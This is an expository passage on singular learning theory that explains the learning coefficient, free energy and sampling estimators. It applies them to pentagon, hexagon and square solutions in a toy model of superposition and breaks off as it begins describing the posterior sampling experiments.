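# Measured learning coefficients of competing solutions in toy models of superposition and in-context regression

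## The learning coefficient and the prediction it makes

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001, is a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, because one can often change their weights, the adjustable numbers, in a coordinated way without changing what the network computes. Classical large-sample results in statistics assume a single isolated best setting, so they fail for these models. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures the complexity of a solution. A solution is a setting of the weights, or a connected family of settings, that carries out one identifiable way of doing the task.

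Researchers can identify the competing solutions in a few small networks. A toy autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can arrange its internal directions as a pentagon or a hexagon. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn to do regression from examples in its prompt either by memorizing the training tasks or by using a method that works for any task. When two such solutions compete, can we use a measured complexity to predict which one wins, and when? The theory gives a definite answer for an idealized learner that follows Bayes' rule, but that answer is a conjecture for real networks, which learn by gradient descent.

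### Loss, prior and posterior

The loss of a weight setting $w$ is its average prediction error. $L_n(w)$ is the average over $n$ training examples, and $L(w)$ is the average over the distribution they come from. The formulas below require the error to be the negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed answer.

Many experiments report squared error instead of negative log likelihood, and converting between them requires an assumption about noise. If we assume the answers are Gaussian around the model's predictions with variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log likelihood equals the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas therefore require half the squared error. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023),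 the source of the polygon measurements, chose a likelihood that implies half the squared error but calculated with the full squared error.

The prior, $\varphi(w)$, is a probability distribution over weights before any data arrive, for instance a bell curve centered on zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each $w$ by the probability that $w$ gave to the data, which is $\exp(-nL_n(w))$, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. What comes out is the posterior:

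$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w).$$

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights rather than choosing one. The posterior "favors" a solution when the region of weights around it holds more probability than the regions around its rivals. A region holds more probability when its loss is lower and when more of its settings do nearly as well as its best. A region whose best loss is slightly worse can therefore outweigh a better one if it contains far more of these near-best settings. The learning coefficient is a measure of how many such settings a region contains.

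### How fast the volume shrinks

Take a solution $w^*$ at a local minimum of $L$, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than $\epsilon$. As the tolerance goes to zero, so does the volume, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define $\lambda$ as the exponent that governs the shrinking:

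$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive integer called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in the simplest cases. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so specifying the weights takes $\lambda$ more bits. A low $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so a relatively large volume remains close to the minimum. The full name of $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, because it describes a neighborhood, while Watanabe's original coefficient described a whole model.

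In a quadratic bowl with $d$ weights, the loss exceeds its minimum by $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The weight vectors with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so $V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda = d/2$. Making the bowl steeper in some directions changes $c$ but not the exponent. If every minimum were a bowl of this kind, all solutions of one network would have $\lambda = d/2$, and the coefficient could not be used to rank them.

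If only the first $r$ weights matter, the loss is $w_1^2 + \dots + w_r^2$, and the remaining $d - r$ weights can vary within a fixed interval without changing it. The set within tolerance $\epsilon$ is a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in $r$ dimensions, extended through a block of fixed size in the others. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{r/2}$, so $\lambda = r/2$, half the number of directions that are not flat. A network with 100 weights and 90 flat directions at its solution has $\lambda = 5$, compared with 50 if no directions were flat. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, similarly interprets $\lambda$ as half the local codimension (the number of missing dimensions) of the set of best weights. Counting directions this way also gives the exact coefficients of several polygon solutions.

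The count works when the best weights form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it. It can fail where such surfaces cross or the loss rises more slowly. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) works through the loss $a^2b^2$ on a square. This loss is zero on both axes, and the near-optimal weights form a thin cross whose area is of order $\epsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\epsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Lau and colleagues give $\lambda = 1/4$ for the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$. All second derivatives vanish at the origin in both examples, so curvature there cannot distinguish them, but the volume exponent can.

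Another reason to work with the exponent $\lambda$ rather than the volume is that the volume at a fixed tolerance depends on the choice of coordinates for the weights, so rescaling a weight changes it. Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Multiplying the loss by a constant also leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so the confusion between squared error and negative log likelihood affects only the loss term of the theory.

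"Complexity" in this sense is relative to a particular network. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately odd model that has one weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has $\lambda = 1/16$ and the identity function has $\lambda = 1/2$. The identity function is simpler by any ordinary standard, but far more weight settings in this model come close to the lookup table because $w^8$ barely changes near $w = 0$. A low coefficient therefore means that relatively many weight settings in this parametrization approximate a solution, even if a person would not find that solution simple.

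### The free energy of a region

To compare two solutions one needs the posterior mass around each. For a region $U$ around $w^*$, let

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U \exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw, \qquad F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U).$$

$Z_n(U)$ is the region's unnormalized posterior mass and $F_n(U)$ its free energy, a name from statistical physics. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Watanabe's free energy formula, applied to one region, is

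$$F_n(U) \approx nL + \lambda \log n + c,$$

with $L$ the loss at the solution, $\lambda$ its learning coefficient and $c$ a term that barely depends on $n$.

The first term grows by the region's average loss with each new example. The second comes from the region's volume. After $n$ examples, the exponential suppresses any weight setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. The remaining settings occupy a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda \log n$. We can check this exactly for the flat-bottomed bowl. Each direction that is not flat contributes a factor of $\int \exp(-nw^2)\,dw = \sqrt{\pi/n}$, which adds $\tfrac12 \log n$ plus a constant to the free energy. A flat direction adds only a constant. With $r$ non-flat directions, the total is $(r/2)\log n$ plus a constant, which matches the value $\lambda = r/2$ found above.

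The remaining term $c$ includes the prior's density near the solution, which penalizes solutions with large weights when the prior is a bell curve centered on zero. The full expansion in Watanabe's review *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) also has a term $-(m-1)\log\log n$, whose size grows very slowly with $n$, and a random remainder that settles into a fixed distribution. Chen and colleagues include both in $c$ and treat $c$ as a constant.

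The formula is a theorem only under certain conditions. For the local version, Lau and colleagues assume that the log likelihood is analytic in the weights (a convergent power series describes it near each point), that the prior is positive at $w^*$, and that no equally good setting in the region is more degenerate (has a lower coefficient) than $w^*$. They also assume "relatively finite variance", which limits how widely the log-likelihood ratio between a weight setting and the best one can fluctuate compared with its mean. This condition holds automatically if the network can represent the true data distribution exactly. They write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The theorem also concerns the limit of large $n$, whereas two solutions compete at some finite $n$. Only an experiment can show whether a few hundred examples are enough for the formula to describe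 the posterior in a given network.

### The condition for a switch

Let solution A be the less accurate one and B the more accurate one. Write $\Delta L = L_A - L_B$ for the loss gap, a positive number, and put $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_B - \lambda_A$ and $\Delta c = c_B - c_A$. Subtracting the two free energies gives

$$F_A - F_B \approx n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \log n - \Delta c.$$

This difference is also the logarithm of the posterior odds of B against A. While it is negative the posterior favors A; once it is positive the posterior favors B. The switch, a Bayesian transition, happens where it crosses zero. If the constants cancel, that point satisfies

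$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

The left side rises steadily once $n$ exceeds 3, so each value of the ratio on the right that is large enough to matter corresponds to one critical sample size. The switch happens at a larger sample size when the complexity difference is bigger, and at a smaller one when the loss gap is bigger. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition for the two regressors and also assumes that the lower-order terms cancel.

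As an invented example, suppose B's coefficient is 2 higher than A's and its loss is 0.02 lower. The ratio of the coefficient gap to the loss gap is 100, and the switch falls at about $n = 647$. The odds are about 11 to 1 for A at 500 examples and about 14 to 1 for B at 800, so the change happens gradually, over a few hundred examples. If the 0.02 was instead a gap in squared error with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the correct gap is 0.01, and the critical sample size moves to about 1,457. If the original gap is right but the constants differ by 3 in A's favor, the switch comes at 821 instead of 647. The accuracy of such a prediction therefore depends on using the right units for the loss and on how the constants are treated, and the constants are the least understood part of the expansion.

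The term $n\,\Delta L$ grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity term grows only with $\log n$, so the more accurate solution, B, always holds more of the posterior eventually. A switch can happen only if the less accurate solution, A, holds more at first, which a lower learning coefficient can make possible. If B has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, it leads from the start and no switch occurs, unless the constants happen to favor A at small $n$. The theory therefore predicts that, as data accumulate, the posterior will switch to solutions with lower loss and higher $\lambda$.

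Chen and colleagues show that, ignoring constants, the posterior can switch from A to B and then to C only if the ratio of added complexity to removed loss is larger at the second switch than at the first. If it is smaller, the posterior skips B and goes straight from A to C.

When the two losses are equal, the term in $n$ disappears and the odds depend only on $\lambda$, again apart from constants. The odds in favor of the solution with the lower coefficient grow like $n$ to the power of the difference in $\lambda$. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient this way, to determine which of several equal-loss algorithms the posterior favors. With equal losses, the posterior does not trade accuracy against simplicity, and it does not switch toward the complex solution as $n$ grows. It can switch toward the simple one if the constants favor the complex solution at small $n$, since the logarithmic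 term eventually outweighs any constant advantage. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a way to bring grokking into the Bayesian picture. In grokking, a network changes late in training from memorizing its examples to using a general rule. This change lowers complexity, and the leading terms alone do not account for it.

However, the losses must be equal on the data at hand. Two solutions that make different predictions may have the same average loss $L$ over the whole distribution and still differ in $L_n$, typically by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplied by $n$, this difference is of order $\sqrt{n}$, which is larger than $\log n$, so random variation in the sample can outweigh the effect of the coefficient. Comparing coefficients alone works for solutions that compute the same function on the data, or that both match the true distribution exactly.

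### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians can derive $\lambda$ by hand only for small or very regular models. For anything else Lau and colleagues supply an estimator. The idea is to let the weights jiggle around the solution and see how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

In this formula $w^*$ is the solution under study, $n$ the number of data points and $L_n$ the average negative log likelihood on them. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over weights $w$ drawn from a distribution that stays near $w^*$:

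$$p(w) \propto \exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Bigr).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ is set to $1/\log n$. At $\beta = 1$ the first part of the exponent would be the same as in the ordinary posterior; a smaller $\beta$ lets the samples reach higher losses. With 1,000 data points, $\beta$ is about 0.145 and $n\beta$ is about 145. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of a spring-like pull toward $w^*$, which keeps the samples from moving to another solution.

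Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starting at $w^*$. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill, adds the pull toward $w^*$, and adds a small amount of Gaussian noise. After a while, the downhill motion and the noise balance, and the visited weights behave approximately like draws from $p(w)$. They then average the losses at these weights, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply the difference by $n\beta$.

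The flat-bottomed bowl shows why $n\beta$ is the right multiplier. Without the spring, the samples in each of the $r$ non-flat directions follow a Gaussian with mean square $1/(2n\beta)$, so the loss rises on average by $r/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $r/2$, the learning coefficient. Movement along the flat directions, however far, does not change the loss. Restoring the spring lowers each non-flat direction's contribution from $1/2$ to $n\beta/(2n\beta + \gamma)$, a negligible change as long as $\gamma$ is small compared with $n\beta$.

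In the bowl, any $\beta$ would work. The choice of $1/\log n$ comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012), which proved that at this temperature the average of $nL_n(w)$ has the same leading terms as the free energy, $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n$. The free energy is an integral that nobody can compute directly for a network of any size, but an average over samples is feasible. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ from that average and dividing by $\log n$ gives the estimator. The local version relies on an unproved conjecture by Lau and colleagues that the spring, for suitable $\gamma$, gives the same coefficient as a sharply bounded region would. The estimates also depend on settings such as the step size, and they can fail in ways that need separate treatment.

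### From the posterior to a training run

The results so far describe the posterior as $n$ grows, but actual networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data. A move from one solution to another during an SGD run is called a training transition, and the free energy formula has no variable for training time. Levine writes that "Watanabe's theorem is Bayesian; gradient descent is not," and in September 2026 he listed connecting the two as an open problem.

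There is some reason to hope that SGD behaves likewise. The sampler in the estimator is gradient descent with added noise, and SGD is already noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and gradient noise that changes slowly across parameter space. Under these assumptions, SGD that has run long enough to reach equilibrium approximately samples from a tempered posterior, one with $\beta$ different from 1. But a run that stays near one solution and later moves to another has not reached equilibrium between the two. With a fixed data set and temperature, the equilibrium distribution does not change, so it cannot by itself predict the order in which a run visits solutions.

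Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) narrow the claim in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, for reasonable settings, its local steady state is effectively a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions the run can reach. The ordinary posterior ignores whether a run can reach a region. Chen and colleagues point out that the posterior can shift from favoring one region to favoring another even if a training run never moves between them, because they are far apart or separated by a high ridge of loss. They see no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and transitions during training.

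Larsson gives a partial theorem for the equal-loss case. He notes that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to seek out degenerate solutions, then studies a continuous-time model of gradient descent with noise of equal strength in all directions. He derives a limiting motion for small learning rates, in which the weights stay on the set of zero-loss settings and are pulled from parts with higher $\lambda$ toward parts with lower $\lambda$. He does not prove that the process itself converges to this limit. The result covers a fixed data sample, analytic losses and movement among settings with equal loss. It does not cover the tradeoff between loss and complexity that the switching condition depends on.

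Experiments in the equal-loss setting are consistent with this. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on small photographs and varied one setting of SGD at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum each led to lower estimated coefficients and better test accuracy, although the training loss fell to zero in most runs. The network's true coefficients are unknown, so only the comparison between runs is informative, and the experiment did not compare two identified solutions.

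Researchers apply the formula to transitions during training by analogy. Carroll and colleagues substitute training time for $n$ and expect a run to approach the simple, less accurate solution first and the complex, accurate one later. They attribute this to an "as-yet-unknown" principle that depends mainly on loss and $\lambda$. The analogy doesn't specify how many training steps correspond to a data point, so it can predict the order of solutions but not the step at which one replaces another. It is also uncertain whether $\lambda$ is well defined at every stage of a run. Training may pause at a saddle, a point from which the loss still decreases in some directions. Levine notes that the volume of weights that do at least as well does not shrink to zero there, so the definition has to change.

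## 2022 to 2023: polygon solutions and their learning coefficients

Testing the theory requires a network for which researchers can list the competing solutions and derive their learning coefficients. The toy model of superposition nearly meets this requirement. With six inputs, it has only 18 weights, and its known solutions are arrangements of arrows in a plane.

### The toy model

Researchers who try to understand neural networks from the inside would like each neuron to stand for one feature of the input. Networks often don't work this way, because they can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition and study it in a small autoencoder. The autoencoder receives $c$ numbers, one per feature, compresses them to $r$ numbers, with $r$ smaller than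 $c$, and tries to rebuild the original $c$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has $r$ rows and $c$ columns, so $Wx$ has only $r$ entries. Multiplying $Wx$ by the transpose $W^\top$ gives $c$ entries again, so the same matrix both compresses and rebuilds the input. The bias $b$ then adds a constant to each entry, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

Column $i$ of the matrix, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$. If only feature $i$ is active, with value $\mu$, then output $j$ is

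$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\, W_i \cdot W_j + b_j).$$

Output $i$ should equal $\mu$ and all the others should be zero. A positive overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$ therefore causes interference, an unwanted signal at output $j$. A negative overlap causes no error there when the bias is zero or negative, because ReLU sets the output to zero. A negative bias also removes weak positive interference, but it distorts the feature's own reconstruction.

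Superposition helps only if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense (usually active), the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, with some interference between them.

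Chen and colleagues take sparsity to its limit, so that exactly one feature is active in each example. Their data distribution picks one of the $c$ features at random, draws a value $\mu$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and sets every other feature to zero. All features are equally important. The loss is then an average over single active features:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\int_0^1 \Big[\big(\mu - \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j + b_j)^2\Big]\,d\mu.$$

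The first term in the brackets is the error in rebuilding the active feature, and the second is the interference that feature causes in the others. Chen and colleagues evaluate the integrals to get an explicit formula for the loss, so they can calculate it for any weights without sampling data. The losses quoted below are full squared errors, which need halving before being used in the free energy formula.

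A network that always outputs zero has a loss of $1/3$, the average of $\mu^2$. Each feature that the network ignores adds $1/(3c)$ to the loss, or about 0.056 when $c = 6$.

### Why regular polygons are solutions

With $r = 2$, the columns of $W$ are arrows in a plane. The model can reconstruct four features without error if the arrows have length 1 and point in directions 90° apart, and the biases are zero. Each feature is then recovered exactly and has zero overlap with its neighbors, and ReLU removes the negative signal it produces at the opposite feature.

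A fifth arrow rules this out, because five arrows cannot all be at least 90° apart. The best compromise is to make the arrows longer and the biases negative. In the regular pentagon, each arrow has length 1.170 and each bias is −0.282. A feature with value 1 then produces 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each of the two neighboring outputs. The neighboring outputs are zero when the feature's value is below about 0.67, and its own output is zero below about 0.21. The hexagon has longer arrows, at 1.321, and a more negative bias, at −0.618. A feature's own output is then zero when its value is below about 0.35, and a feature with value 1 produces 0.25 at each neighboring output.

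Chen and colleagues prove that these polygons are critical points of the loss, settings where all its first derivatives are zero. If $k$ arrows have equal lengths, equal biases and equal angles between them, then by symmetry the derivative of the loss with respect to length is the same at every corner, and likewise for the biases and angles. The angles must add up to 360°, so widening one means narrowing others, and because their derivatives are equal, these changes cancel to first order. The remaining conditions, one for the common length and one for the common bias, give two polynomial equations in two unknowns. They solved these numerically and found an admissible solution for each $k$ from 5 to 8. For $k$ above 8 that is not a multiple of 4, they checked every case up to 203 and found none. They conjecture that polygons with more than 8 corners are critical points when the number of corners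 is a multiple of 4.

*Spectral Superposition*, a theoretical paper from 2026, reaches a related conclusion for the same kind of network without assuming a polygon. It reports that trained models use nearly all of their available capacity. It proves that if they use all of it, the features fall into groups that each form a tight frame, a set of vectors spread equally over every direction of the space it occupies. A regular polygon is a tight frame in a plane. The paper also argues that such arrangements are stable under continuous-time gradient descent.

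### Spare features and dead corners

A $k$-gon can have fewer corners than the network has features ($k < c$). The $c - k$ spare features then have arrows of length zero in the standard form. If a spare feature's bias is negative, its output is always zero.

A spare feature can also have a positive bias, which makes its output the same positive number for every input. The constant output that minimizes squared error is the feature's mean. Each feature is active in one example out of $c$ and averages $1/2$ when active, so the best bias is $1/(2c)$, or $1/12$ for six features. Outputting the mean instead of zero lowers the loss by the square of the mean, $1/144 \approx 0.0069$. Chen and colleagues mark such a bias with a plus sign, so a pentagon whose sixth feature has a positive bias is a 5⁺-gon.

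In a further variant of the square, a corner's bias is so negative that its output never switches on, even for its own feature. Chen and colleagues mark such a dead corner with a minus sign, so a 4⁺⁻-gon has one spare feature with a positive bias and one dead corner. Each dead corner adds another $1/18$ to the loss when $c = 6$. A square with four dead corners and no positive bias always outputs zero.

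For $c = 6$ this gives 18 known families. Squares can have zero to four dead corners and zero to two positive spare biases, which makes 15 combinations. The other three families are the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues do not claim that this list is complete, and other critical points may exist, especially at high loss.

### Deriving the coefficients by counting

For the hexagon and both pentagons, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions that are not flat. The hexagon has 18 weights, made up of two coordinates for each of its six arrows, plus six biases. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every overlap unchanged, so one direction is flat. The matrix of second derivatives shows that no other direction is flat, so $\lambda = 17/2 = 8.5$.

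The pentagon has a spare arrow $W_6$ and a spare bias $b_6$. As long as $b_6$ is negative and the arrow is short, neither affects the loss, because feature 6's output stays at zero and its signal to the five corners is too weak to overcome their biases of −0.282. The arrow's two coordinates and the bias therefore give three free directions. That leaves $18 - 1 - 3 = 14$ directions that affect the loss, so $\lambda = 7$.

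In the 5⁺-gon the sixth output is always on. Moving $b_6$ away from $1/12$ makes the constant guess worse, and any change in $W_6$ makes the sixth output vary with the other features, so all three free directions disappear. Chen and colleagues computed the second derivatives and found that the loss curves upward in every direction except the rotation, so $\lambda$ is 8.5 again.

| Solution ($c = 6$) | Directions that change the loss | Derived $\lambda$ | Loss (squared error) |
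|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 14 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 17 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 17 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The theory concerns tradeoffs like the one between the 5-gon, which is simpler, and the 6-gon, which is more accurate. The 5⁺-gon is as complex as the 6-gon and less accurate, so the leading terms of the free energy favor the 6-gon at every sample size.

The same count works for other numbers of features. Each ignored feature adds three weights and three flat directions, so a standard $k$-gon with $k$ from 5 to 8 has $\lambda = (3k-1)/2$ whatever the value of $c$. This gives 10 for the heptagon and 11.5 for the octagon. Adding a corner can raise the loss. For $c = 8$, Chen and colleagues' formulas give a loss of 0.1145 for the heptagon with one ignored feature and 0.1155 for the octagon, because the interference from the eighth corner adds slightly more loss than ignoring the feature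 would. With eight features, the octagon has both a higher learning coefficient and a higher loss than the heptagon, so the leading terms never favor it.

Counting also shows how complex these polygons are in the sense Chen and colleagues use, which is the amount of information needed to specify a solution. A pentagon leaves the sixth arrow and its bias free within limits, whereas a hexagon fixes everything except its orientation. A square with dead corners leaves even more free. If two adjacent corners are dead, a quarter of the plane has no effect on any output, and the spare arrows can move within it.

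### Squares and the missing second derivative

Squares are harder to treat because the loss is not twice differentiable at them. Neighboring arrows of a square are exactly perpendicular and the corners' biases are exactly zero, so every neighboring output is at the kink of the ReLU. If the angle between two neighbors widens slightly, their overlap becomes negative, the ReLU removes it, and the loss does not change. If the angle narrows slightly, interference appears and the loss rises with the square of the change. The curvature is zero on one side and positive on the other, so the matrix of second derivatives depends on the direction of approach.

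Chen and colleagues handle this by dividing the neighborhood of the square into regions where the loss is smooth and counting directions in each. For $c = 4$ they obtain four values, 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5. With one dead corner the values are 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and with three they run from 1 to 2.5. With all four corners dead, the loss is constant nearby, so $\lambda = 0$. They write that the theoretical values for squares with $c > 4$ are unknown, although one of their tables repeats the $c = 4$ values for the square with five features.

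The definition of $\lambda$ through volumes doesn't need second derivatives, and it gives the ordinary square a single value. For $c = 4$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, each length and each bias can deviate only by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and an angle can narrow only by about the same amount. A slightly negative bias could cancel the interference from a narrower angle, but a bias large enough to do so would itself add a comparable amount of loss. The four angles add up to 360°, so none can widen unless another narrows. All 11 directions other than the rotation therefore have a width of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 11/2 = 5.5$, the highest value on the list.

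For $c = 6$ the same reasoning gives a higher number. The square has two spare arrows, and any spare arrow points within 45° of some corner. That corner's bias is zero, so nothing blocks the interference, and the spare arrow must also have a length of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ or less. Only the rotation and the two spare biases remain free, so $\lambda = 15/2 = 7.5$. The pentagon's negative biases leave room for a spare arrow, so its coefficient is 7, which would make it simpler than the square as well as more accurate. Chen and colleagues do not make this argument, and it does not fit the idea that polygons grow more complex as they gain corners. But the exponent describes vanishingly small tolerances, and the tolerance at a few hundred data points is not that small. The relative complexity of squares and pentagons at realistic sample sizes is therefore less certain than that of pentagons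 and hexagons.

### Later derivations for three-layer networks

Since 2023, mathematicians have derived more learning coefficients for networks with one hidden layer, which they call three-layer networks. Miki Aoyagi obtained values for deep linear networks and for three-layer networks with ReLU units in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025). Such derivations are difficult partly because algebraic geometers, who call the learning coefficient the log canonical threshold, have mostly studied it over the complex numbers. It behaves differently over the real numbers, which are the case needed in statistics.

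Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proves an upper bound for settings where some hidden units are redundant. The bound counts independent terms in the Taylor expansion of the model, starting with those of lowest order in the redundant units' input weights. The output weights of these units limit the number of terms counted, and their input weights limit the sum of the terms' orders. Half the resulting count bounds what the redundant units add to $\lambda$.

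The bound does not apply to the polygons. Kurumadani assumes separate input and output weights, but the toy model uses one matrix for both. The proof also requires an activation function without a kink, which excludes ReLU. Finally, it requires that the network can match the true distribution exactly, and no polygon with six features has zero loss.

Even a careful count can overestimate $\lambda$ at a point where surfaces of equally good weights cross. For example, a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has eight weights, so $\lambda$ would be 4 if the loss were bowl-shaped around its minimum. If the true output is pure noise, Kurumadani's rule lowers this to 2, but the exact value, known since 2005, is 1.5. The counts for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon avoid this problem because their equally good weights form smooth surfaces.

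### What the estimator gives

The pentagons and the hexagon have derived learning coefficients, which can be used to check the sampling estimator. Chen and colleagues applied the estimator to all 18 families with $c = 6$. They used 5,000 data points and a weak pull toward the starting point ($\gamma = 0.1$), and ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each solution.

The main difficulty was keeping the sampler near the solution being measured. If the step size was too large, a chain started at a high-loss square solution could move to a different solution with lower loss. The chain's average loss then drops below its starting loss, and the estimate can become negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the step sizes by hand so that most chains in each group stayed near their starting solution. They discarded any chain in which more than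 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting solution, and averaged the rest.

| Solution ($c = 6$) | Loss, no positive spare bias | $\hat\lambda$, no positive spare bias | $\hat\lambda$, one | $\hat\lambda$, two | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 4 dead corners | 0.333 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.0000005 |
| Square, 3 dead corners | 0.278 | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 0.000001 |
| Square, 2 dead corners | 0.222 | 1.69 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 0.000001 |
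| Square, 1 dead corner | 0.167 | 2.99 | 3.39 | 4.10 | 0.000005 |
| Square, no dead corners | 0.111 | 5.30 | 5.76 | 6.20 | 0.00001 |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7.71 | 9.91 | – | 0.00005 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 9.03 | – | – | 0.00005 |

The estimates are 6 to 17% too high for the solutions with derived values: 7.71 against 7 for the 5-gon, 9.91 against 8.5 for the 5⁺-gon, and 9.03 against 8.5 for the 6-gon. The standard deviations across chains are 0.85, 1.27 and 0.59, so each error is about one standard deviation. Two of the estimates exceed 9, the largest value possible at a minimum of a smooth loss with 18 weights. The estimates correctly rank the 5-gon lowest. They also rank the 5⁺-gon above the 6-gon, though the derived values are equal, but the spread between chains is large enough to account for that gap.

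Chen and colleagues conclude that the ordering of the estimates agrees with theory, including for the squares, where estimates rise as the number of dead corners falls. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the step size rises along with the estimates. In the sampler's standard form, the noise added to a weight at each step has a variance equal to the step size, so over 10,000 steps noise alone would move a weight by about 0.07 at the smallest step size and about 0.7 at the largest. If a chain has not had time to spread out, the measured rise in loss is too small and the estimate is too low. Some of the increase from the top of the table to the bottom could therefore come from the step sizes.

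Comparisons at equal step size do not have this problem. Squares with three dead corners and squares with two share a step size, and their estimates of 1.02 and 1.69 are in the expected order. Within each row of squares, every additional positive bias raises the estimate, by 0.48 on average. This is close to the 0.5 that losing a single direction would contribute. It also fits the volume argument for the ordinary square, where the spare arrow could not move anyway, so fixing the bias removes only one degree of freedom. In the pentagon, where the arrow was free to move, the derived increase is 1.5.

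The estimate for the ordinary square is 5.30, well below the 7.5 from the volume argument. Nearby settings with lower loss could explain part of the difference. With 5,000 data points, the estimator's multiplier $n\beta$ is about 587. If a spare bias drifts from negative to about $1/12$ during sampling, the loss falls by 0.0069, and that sample lowers the estimate by about 4, or about 2 if the sampler used half the squared error. The test for escaped chains can miss this drift. Ordinary fluctuations around a solution with $\lambda = 7.5$ raise the loss by about 0.013, so a sample with a positive spare bias can still have a higher loss than the starting point.

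The uncertainty about squares matters for the comparison with experiments. Chen and colleagues predict the posterior using derived coefficients for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon, but they rely on these estimates for the squares. Predictions about a switch from square to pentagon therefore depend on the estimator, but the predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon does not.

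## 2023: which polygon the posterior favored

The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, but the pentagon has a lower learning coefficient, 7 versus 8.5. If the free energy formula holds at realistic sample sizes, the posterior should favor the pentagon when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are many. Chen and colleagues tested this by drawing weight settings from the posterior and counting how many formed each polygon.

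### Sampling weights and sorting them

They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves a chain through weight settings by a random rule. Over a long enough run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior mass. Their version, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), uses the gradient of the log posterior to make long moves and ends each move when the path starts to double back. Unlike the sampler that estimates $\lambda$, NUTS is not pulled toward one solution, so its chains can move from one polygon to another.

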